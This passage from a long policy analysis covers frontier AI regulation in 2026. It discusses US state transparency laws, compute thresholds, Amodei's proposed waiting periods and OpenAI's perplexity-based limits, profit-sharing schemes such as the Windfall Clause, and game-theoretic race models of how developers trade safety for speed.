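| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours, to a new state office | No |

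Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation.

The American laws mostly avoid defining a safe model. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize the developer for breaking its promises or lying about them. A company that learns something new can revise its framework and publish the change, which makes the rules easy to correct. But this approach also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

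So far, the clearest public evidence that California's SB 53 has had an effect is in company paperwork. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law alongside its existing safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and keep another "for real". There may be a legitimate reason for having two, since a company may want to keep its legal duties separate from policies that go beyond them. But if engineers make their decisions from the older policy, the law has changed little about how they work.

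That is roughly what one would expect at the most careful companies. When Amodei called for a federal transparency standard in 2025, he said that Anthropic already disclosed this kind of information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might stop disclosing it as models became more powerful. Such a law can therefore succeed without visibly changing the leading companies, if it stops them from getting worse. It should make more difference at a company that would otherwise publish nothing.

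Transparency was also supposed to give legislators evidence for better laws. In his June essay, Amodei emphasizes the evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that turned out to pose serious cybersecurity risks. He does not cite anything that a developer had to file under a state law.

EU law gives companies a stronger reason to change their behaviour than California's does. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the New York law has not yet taken effect, so it is too soon to tell whether either law has made models safer.

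### Counting operations

These laws decide who must comply based partly on the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform during a training run. Hibbard's 2003 draft also had a computing threshold, but it was based on speed.

If an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak 10¹⁵ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 10,000 chips. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times higher, so reaching it in the same 29 days would take 100,000 chips. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $14 million and the larger one about $140 million.

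A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. An outsider can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran. But legislators care about what a model can do, and the relationship between training computation and ability changes over time.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, below both. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason in 2024 for vetoing SB 1047, a stricter California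 bill. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

A threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more and more ordinary models will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and their makers will have to do risk assessments for systems far behind the frontier. So a fixed number may eventually cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

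Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The government would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare small companies, but they would also exempt a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

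Computing power works better for deciding whose models officials should examine than for measuring danger. If a covered model turns out to be harmless, examining it has wasted some time and money. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse because nobody examines it, which is the best argument for the yearly review.

### Amodei's five principles

By 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wanted a law to control the pace of development as well as test its products. His outline has five parts:

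- Frontier companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers licensed by the government, examine models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
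- Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next ones. An agency can extend the wait.
- An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability unless their safety has improved to match.

The outline avoids several of the failures that critics predict. It covers internal use, which matters because a company could do a lot of dangerous research with a model it never sells. It uses capability thresholds where others would cap computing power. According to Hot Air's summary, officials could block a model only through a defined administrative process, and companies could share sensitive parts of their risk assessments with evaluators or regulators without publishing them. Amodei also wants companies that comply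 with the law to remain open to lawsuits, so a careless company would gain less from official approval.

The waiting period is the most specific of the five. It is meant to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement by giving them time to study each model before it helps make another. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that this was so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would total 360 to 540 days.

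Even those totals overstate the delay, because the company can keep working with its older model during each wait. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so it loses only 45 days. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the company does only nine days' worth and loses 81. The rule therefore delays research little while AI gives researchers modest help, and more as each new model brings a bigger jump in speed, which is sensible for a rule about runaway progress. The calculation also partly supports Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that progress could still speed up dramatically.

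The company or someone else also has to decide what counts as helping to build the next model. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt. But an engineer who uses the new model to find bugs in the company's training software might be doing safety work, capability research or both. An inspector would need detailed records to tell which, and would probably have to work inside the company, so the waiting period depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

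The capability limits could slow development more than the waits, but the essay doesn't propose values for them, so an agency would have to choose. Leaving the choice to an agency follows Collingridge's advice, since an agency can change a number much faster than Congress can amend a statute. It also means that legislators who vote for the law can't know how strict it will be.

### OpenAI's limits and the proposed ban

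OpenAI's memo of the same day has a similar gap. It grew out of a 22 November proposal by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thought AI might help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress could then move faster than work on monitoring and safety.

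The memo would make monitoring the main test for crossing the first limit, because OpenAI finds that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that OpenAI's leaders also think humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

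OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, usually a word or piece of a word. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/10 every time, its perplexity is 10. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean, so probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 for two correct tokens give a perplexity of 8.

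Two companies can get different scores for equally good models. Suppose both models give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰, but one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80. The first model's perplexity score is 2⁴, or 16, and the second's is 2⁵, or 32. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the score per character instead of per token, but they would also have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data.

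Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. At present, a limit based on these scores would rely on each company to score its own models. Computing power is a cruder measure, but an inspector can check it by counting chips.

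Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would act before a better measure exists. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, Common Dreams reports. Sanders compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

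Compliance with the permanent ban would also be hard to measure. A developer may not know that a system surpasses people until after training it, and today's models already beat people at some tasks while failing at others. Officials would need an earlier warning sign, such as computing power or the results of tests on weaker models.

The temporary pause is easier to justify under the Collingridge dilemma, because it keeps the technology from becoming more entrenched while the government works out the rules. It also gives companies a strong reason to want regulations quickly, whereas without a pause they gain when Congress is slow. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, thinks the benefits are very large, and believes AI can be built safely. Zvi replied that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that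 included every relevant country and company. The fear of authoritarian rivals would not apply to that pause, so Amodei would have to defend his position on the other two grounds.

### Who gains from the rules

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on the fixed cost of compliance, which does burden smaller companies more among those the law covers. If risk reports, outside evaluators and incident reporting cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion.

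But the heaviest burden falls on companies that have just crossed the threshold, and these are few and already large. Lawmakers could also phase in the duties as companies grow. Makers of small custom models are exempt, but they could still be hurt indirectly if they build their products on a frontier model and officials block its next version.

A legislator who fears both regulatory capture and a dangerous model from an unknown team has to trade one risk against the other, because exempting more companies weakens the charge of capture but leaves more developers unexamined.

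Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, argues that the outside evaluators would come from a safety movement with close personal and financial links to Anthropic, so the company would have friends inside all its competitors. The article relies heavily on personal connections, which don't show that an evaluator would falsify a result. METR, the nonprofit that began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices in October, soon published a finding that AI help had made the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An assessor under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to publicize that during a debate about runaway self-improvement. Even so, the field is small and depends on a few donors, so a government that licenses evaluators should make them disclose their funding and bar them from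 evaluating companies in which they have a stake.

The most serious evidence of industry influence comes from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law. He said that Anthropic had used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, which dates from October. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry-created draft that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agreed with much of the November essay but did not believe the company's lobbyists would follow it.

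Sacks objects to rules that are too heavy for small companies, while the October draft suggests that large companies would prefer light rules for themselves. Both can be forms of regulatory capture, but they need opposite remedies. If an official responded to Sacks by weakening the rules, large companies would get more of what the October draft offered them.

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation sometimes got it accused of regulatory capture. The best reply to that charge is his November outline, in which he asks for a federal law that states can exceed and wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would ask for a single national rule that replaced state laws, and for immunity if it complied. Leaving the companies unregulated doesn't remove their influence either,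 since under the White House accord they police one another.

An essay commits a company to much less than a statute does, though. Bullock proposed writing the strong bill that the essay describes to see whether Anthropic would support it, and he predicted that it would not. Amodei has promised that passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities.

### What the new Congress could pass

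Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the new Democratic majority would have to win over four Republicans before President Trump considered a veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. A ban on superintelligence looks very unlikely to get that far, and Amodei's full outline isn't much more likely to.

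A compromise is more plausible because the administration also wants a federal statute from Congress, as the surest way to override state AI laws. Democrats could offer national rules on some subjects in return for mandatory testing of frontier models. Zvi, for example, would accept national rules on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier safety. The October draft shows how such a bargain could go wrong if Congress removed state protections and got very little federal power in return.

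A bad bargain would also be hard to correct. If a state law fails, other states can try something different, and Congress can learn from the results. If a federal law stopped states from experimenting, undoing it would take a majority in a later Congress and a president willing to sign the repeal. Until Congress acts, states can keep passing laws without the president's signature.

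## The case for designing institutions before the race is decided

Legislators find it hard to write good rules for AI because they don't know what it will be able to do. Not knowing who will build the most powerful systems may actually help, because a company or country that could still lose has a reason to want protection for the losers. The early-institutions claim is that people must design rules and shared bodies before anyone knows who will win the race. The argument for it has four steps:

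1. Parties that do not know who will win can agree on fair terms.
2. Once one party is clearly ahead, it has no reason to agree.
3. Institutions take years to build.
4. People must therefore design them early, while the winner is still unknown.

Governments could act on this argument by signing a treaty, or companies could do so by binding themselves by contract. The Collingridge dilemma applies only in part, because people can decide how to share the profits and power from advanced AI without knowing how to test a model for danger.

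### The veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own class, wealth or talents. Nobody can design the rules to suit themselves. Anyone might turn out to be poor, which gives everyone a reason to care how the rules treat the poor.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about AI in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he presents collaboration as a way to avoid a race. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom thinks collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from it. He admits that starting early is difficult because the project doesn't yet look important.

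Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a moral norm, which needs no formal agreement. His "common good principle" is that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit everyone, guided by ethical ideals that most people hold. A company could still keep its profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with everyone. States could make a similar promise that would apply if one of them ever produced more than, say, 90 per cent of the world's output. This approach puts industry leadership before regulation, since Bostrom thought responsible people and organizations could adopt the principle voluntarily and governments could later put a more precise version into laws and treaties.

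One member of the reading group expected everyone to support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and thought that nobody with an advantage would share with competitors or enemies. Supporters of early institutions have the same worry, so they want more than a norm.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compare early agreement to insurance. Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Most parties would therefore gain from a scheme that shared some of the winnings. But they concede that advanced AI is more likely to be built in some places than others. Unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, who know nothing about their own position, developers know how many chips they have and how well their last model performed, so any terms they agree on will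 partly reflect those advantages.

### Splitting the prize

Suppose two equally matched developers compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each can expect 50 on average. If they dislike risk, as most people do when the stakes are high, both will prefer a certain 50 to the gamble, so they will agree to split the prize equally.

If one developer's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it expects 90 on average, so it refuses an equal split. But it may accept less than 90 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of getting nothing.

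How much less the leader would accept depends on how strongly it dislikes risk. A common textbook assumption is that the value of a sum to its owner grows with the square root of the sum, so that 100 is worth 10 units of satisfaction and 25 is worth 5. The leader's 90 per cent chance of winning 100 is then worth 9 units, the same as receiving 81 for certain. The weaker developer's 10 per cent chance is worth 1 unit, the same as receiving 1 for certain. Both therefore gain from any split that gives the leader more than 81 and less than 99, such as 85 for the leader and 15 for the weaker developer.

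| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Amount left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

So even a clear leader has something to gain from an agreement unless it is certain to win, though it can demand better terms as its lead grows.

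The developers' beliefs about their odds matter more than the true odds. If two equal developers each think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 56.25 out of 100. Together they want 112.5, so no division can satisfy them both. An early deal can therefore fail through overconfidence even when neither side is ahead.

All the gains in the table come from a dislike of risk. A developer that cares only about its average winnings needs at least 90 to agree when its chance of winning is 90 per cent, and its rival needs at least 10, so neither gains from a deal. Companies may come fairly close to this, because their investors can protect themselves by owning shares in several rivals. A country can't easily do the same, nor can a person whose freedom is at stake. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, most people would rather have power over their own life than a 10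 per cent chance of power over ten lives.

If racing could destroy the prize, even a company that doesn't mind risk has a reason to share it. If the prize is worth 100 and racing has a 20 per cent chance of destroying it, a leader that would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of winning can expect 72 on average, and its rival 8. An agreement that removed the danger would give them another 20 to divide.

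A very large prize also makes a small share worth having. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. On the square-root assumption, a developer would prefer a guaranteed 95 per cent share to racing for everything, unless its chance of winning exceeded about 97 per cent. The others may therefore have much longer to secure a share if they ask for only a modest one.

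But most people have no chance of winning the race and so have nothing to trade. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk of a catastrophe, so they think fairness entitles her to some of the benefits. Rawls's veil of ignorance would protect her because the people behind it don't know whether they are that girl, whereas two developers bargaining over a prize know they aren't.

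### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed Bostrom's idea about profits into a possible contract. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would be legally binding once signed.

The payments would depend on the company's annual profit as a share of the world's economic output. The report's illustrative rates work like income-tax bands, so each rate applies only to profit within its band.

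| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that part of the profit the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

The large payments start when a company's profits reach 1 per cent of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06 per cent. The band below that level, where the payment rate is 1 per cent, would let the company and the body distributing the money practise while the sums were still fairly small. Linking the bands to world output also means nobody has to guess today how large a profit will count as huge in 2060.

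In the report's main example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of that profit.

The promise is cheap to make early because the payments are unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a company has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They multiply each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, which makes the series worth about $65 billion in 2019. One per cent of that is about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual way to apply a 10 per cent discount rate, gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion.

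In return, the company might find it easier to recruit staff who care about its social effects, and governments might be less inclined to seize its profits. It would get these benefits soon after signing and pay for them decades later, if ever.

A company's directors would also have to justify the promise to shareholders. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, compares the promise to stock options. Facebook gave its chief executive options in 2005, a year when the company was valued at only $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. The options looked reasonable when the company granted them, and American courts judge such decisions by what directors could expect at the time.

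The expected cost rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. Suppose the company now has a 20 per cent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in ten years. By the report's method, the promise would cost about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much as before. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "the clock is ticking".

The report also concedes that companies with a better chance of a windfall will probably be less willing to sign, so those that do sign may be the least likely to pay. Investors might also prefer rivals that haven't signed. The report suggests that companies could pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on the profits, but it admits that the whole idea may not be worth pursuing if the wrong incentives can't be avoided.

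Even if everyone signed the clause, it would share only the money. O'Keefe and colleagues mostly leave aside who should control advanced AI, and nothing in their contract would stop a dangerous training run. The contract might still make the race less intense by reducing the value of winning, an effect other researchers have modelled formally.

### Making the winner pay

A company that owed $488 billion a year could spend tens of billions on lawyers and lobbyists and still save money if that freed it from the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that the company might also bribe or threaten officials, or use its AI to win in court. They suggest writing the contract under laws with a wide reach and giving the recipients an ownership stake. The recipients could also have the right to use any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in litigation.

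Ordinary contract law may be too weak even against a company that obeys the courts. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a Windfall Clause could be practically unenforceable because English courts might award too little in damages and often be unable to offer another remedy.

OpenAI's history shows that an early promise can change long before a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the company as a precedent because it had limited the profits its investors could receive. OpenAI dropped that limit when it restructured in 2025, without needing superhuman AI to defeat anyone.

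A tax would be more enforceable than a private contract, but a legislature that waited for the windfall would face the same powerful company. A winner may also share willingly if it fears something worse. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the profits. The company was willing to share, but it chose the amount, and the people of the Congo had no say in whether to accept.

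The public could instead secure its share of the gains from AI before anyone wins the race. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 policy recommendations included a public wealth fund. The company later discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take far more, through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies, paid in shares. As The Next Web (2026) noted, both plans are based on the idea that the public should have a claim before private shareholders collect most of the gains.

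At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, its 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion and Sanders's half $700 billion. The plans also differ as insurance, because a stake in OpenAI alone pays off only if OpenAI does well, while a fund with half of every leading company would gain no matter which of them won.

President Trump said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His template was the government's purchase of 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, which came with no seat on the board. A similar deal would give the government a share of an AI company's profits, and therefore a financial reason to let a risky model go on sale, but no vote on how the company builds its models.

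### Early designs and late crises

The design of an early institution depends on a forecast of how the technology will develop. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that an international AI project might need almost complete isolation from the outside world. Brundage replied in a reading group on the book that such secrecy makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". Since then, companies have developed AI through a long series of commercial products. If governments had built an isolated laboratory in 2015, they might have spent a decade guarding it while companies developed the technology elsewhere.

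People who negotiate early can also choose terms that suit themselves. The AI Safety Book's *Other Cooperation Mechanisms* warns that the veil of ignorance can foster dangerous collusion as well as useful cooperation. For example, if rival AI companies agreed to share the prize, each would have less reason to expose another's unsafe model.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* still supports some early agreements. It favours letting private parties make deals about their future wealth and values, with safeguards, and suggests that diplomats prepare frameworks for treaties on sharing resources. A companion piece, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, warns that people could commit themselves to enormous consequences before they are wise enough to judge them. It proposes requiring parties to show that they understand a deal, limiting the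 share of future resources they can stake, and letting deals be cancelled if they were clearly misconceived from the start.

These safeguards create a problem. If a winner can easily cancel a deal, it doesn't protect the losers, but if nobody can cancel it, a mistake may last for a very long time. An outside judge could help. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could ask an independent global body to release it from the Windfall Clause if a fair tax had replaced the clause, but couldn't release itself.

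The main alternative to designing institutions early is to wait for a crisis. A frightened government may accept within weeks a measure it has resisted for years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and signed a partial ban in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis may have persuaded the leaders to sign, but their diplomats already had a draft to work from, because the Americans and British had proposed a partial ban before the crisis began.

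Bostrom and colleagues fear that hurried legislators will pass bad rules, and note that international institutions usually take years or decades to plan and set up. They also want institutions that can act much faster than an ordinary treaty negotiation once AI starts to change quickly. Designing such institutions early is a more modest task, because the designer can leave the details open and settle who will decide them and how. The White House accord shows that a quick agreement made without preparation can leave standards unsettled. Six companies signed it within weeks of Amodei's September appeal, and they were still working out minimum standards for internal controls in December.

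### Is it still early enough?

The difficulty Bostrom described in 2014 has mostly disappeared, because almost everyone who would have to negotiate now sees advanced AI as important. The best time for a deal is probably after the parties take the prize seriously and before any of them is confident of winning it. Late 2026 looks close to that time for American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. If the value a company places on a share of the prize grows with the square root of the share's size, four equally matched companies would each accept as little as 6.25% instead of a one-in-four chance at all of it, which leaves 75% to bargain over.

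However, each company can see its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. A company that has just made a breakthrough has a reason to reject an equal split, and one that is falling behind has a reason to propose it. A lead of a few months could also become decisive if AI systems take over the research.

The odds between the United States and China are less even. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. It's harder to estimate how many months ahead American models are, and the companies' policy arguments imply different answers. Meta's warning about a one-month delay implies a very thin lead, while Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days imply a longer one, provided that export controls on chips hold China back.

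If American leaders put their chance of winning at 90 per cent, they would want at least 81 of the 100 in the earlier example. China would accept the remaining 19 only if it thought its own chance was below about 44 per cent. A deal could therefore be reached even with a clear American lead, but its terms would be very unequal, and each government would have to trust the other to share what it won. Trump's comment that "Whoever wins AI wins", which CoinGape quotes, suggests he sees little value in second place. That ought to make insurance attractive to anyone unsure of winning, but he has used the point to argue against slowing down.

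Forethought thinks the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, may be "the last period of shared ignorance" about some of the explosion's most lasting results. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI might begin to contribute major advances in training methods in 2027. If it does, a new international body that takes several years to negotiate will probably arrive after the odds in the race have shifted. Companies could sign a profit-sharing contract much sooner, and Congress could create a public fund if it had the votes. Limits on what developers may train would take longer to agree on, because the parties would also need a way to check compliance.

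## How race models treat developers' incentives

How much a profit-sharing contract would calm the race to build advanced AI depends on how badly each developer wants to win, what it knows about its rivals and how much speed it gains by cutting safety. Researchers have put these quantities into race models to work out what developers would do if they pursued only their own interests. Researchers can use these models to test whether an argument is logically consistent, including the arguments that developers will restrain themselves and that only a law can restrain them, but not to predict how a real company will behave.

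### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

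Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the enmity to a loser, where enmity is how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the follower can let it win, which gives the follower a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average. Or the follower can overtake by choosing a safety just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, or nearly 0.4 on average. Overtaking has the higher expected value, so the leader can't choose a safety of 0.6 and stay ahead.

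To find what it can afford, call the leader's safety S, the gap d and the enmity e. The follower gets (1 − e) × S if it waits and just under S − d if it overtakes. It has no reason to overtake when

S − d ≤ (1 − e) × S, which simplifies to S ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. This is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. With a gap of 0.2, it works out as follows:

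| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader would prefer full safety in every row. It accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster in the first row only because the follower would accept a higher one. A developer can therefore sincerely want safety and still take enormous risks, which is roughly how the heads of the laboratories describe their position.

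### More teams and more information

The calculation is different when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With n equally placed teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, m. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/m, and winning instead of losing is worth e × S. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. This loss equals the gain when S = m/(e × n), so safety falls as the number of teams rises. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

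Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
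| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

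The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that knows a rival is right behind it will cut safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand has to choose a safety level that suits an average race. This result, which would count against making developers publish what their AI systems can do, assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once. In newer race models, developers can respond to one another, and secrecy does more harm.

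### Adding a minimum standard

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator, but it's easy to add one. In the first row of the earlier table, the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 1. If a law made both teams choose a safety of at least 0.8, the follower could no longer overtake by choosing less safety than that, so the leader could choose 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to zero, even though the law didn't require full safety.

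Suppose the teams only promise to stay at 0.8 or above. If the leader chooses 1, the follower expects to gain nothing by keeping its promise, because it places no value on a rival's success. If it breaks the promise and chooses just under 0.8, it wins and has almost an 80 per cent chance of success. The leader anticipates this and cuts its own safety, and both teams return to their original safety levels. At an enmity of 0.2, the follower gets 0.8 from letting the leader win and slightly less from overtaking, so it keeps the promise, but two such teams would have reached full safety without one.

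If a law binds only the leader, the leader can't go below a safety level of 0.8, so the follower wins with a level just under 0.6 and the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent. That is half the chance without a law, but the more capable team loses, so it would have good reason to oppose the law or demand that it cover everyone. The improvement depends on the follower fearing disaster as much as the leader does, since a follower that didn't care would choose no safety at all.

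### The band where developers choose badly

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choice. Companies may instead copy whatever seems to work for others, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study in *To regulate or not*. In their main model, 100 virtual developers race in pairs, and the less successful tend to imitate the more successful.

A safe developer follows precautions at every step of the race. An unsafe one ignores them, moves s times as fast and loses everything with probability p. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. Developers also earn a little along the way, but these earnings hardly matter if the prize is large and can be won soon.

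If a safe developer that took the whole prize would earn 1 per unit of time, each developer can expect to earn:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | s × (1 − p) | s × (1 − p)/2 |

The unsafe developer's earnings are multiplied by s because it reaches the prize sooner. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > s × (1 − p)/2, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/s.

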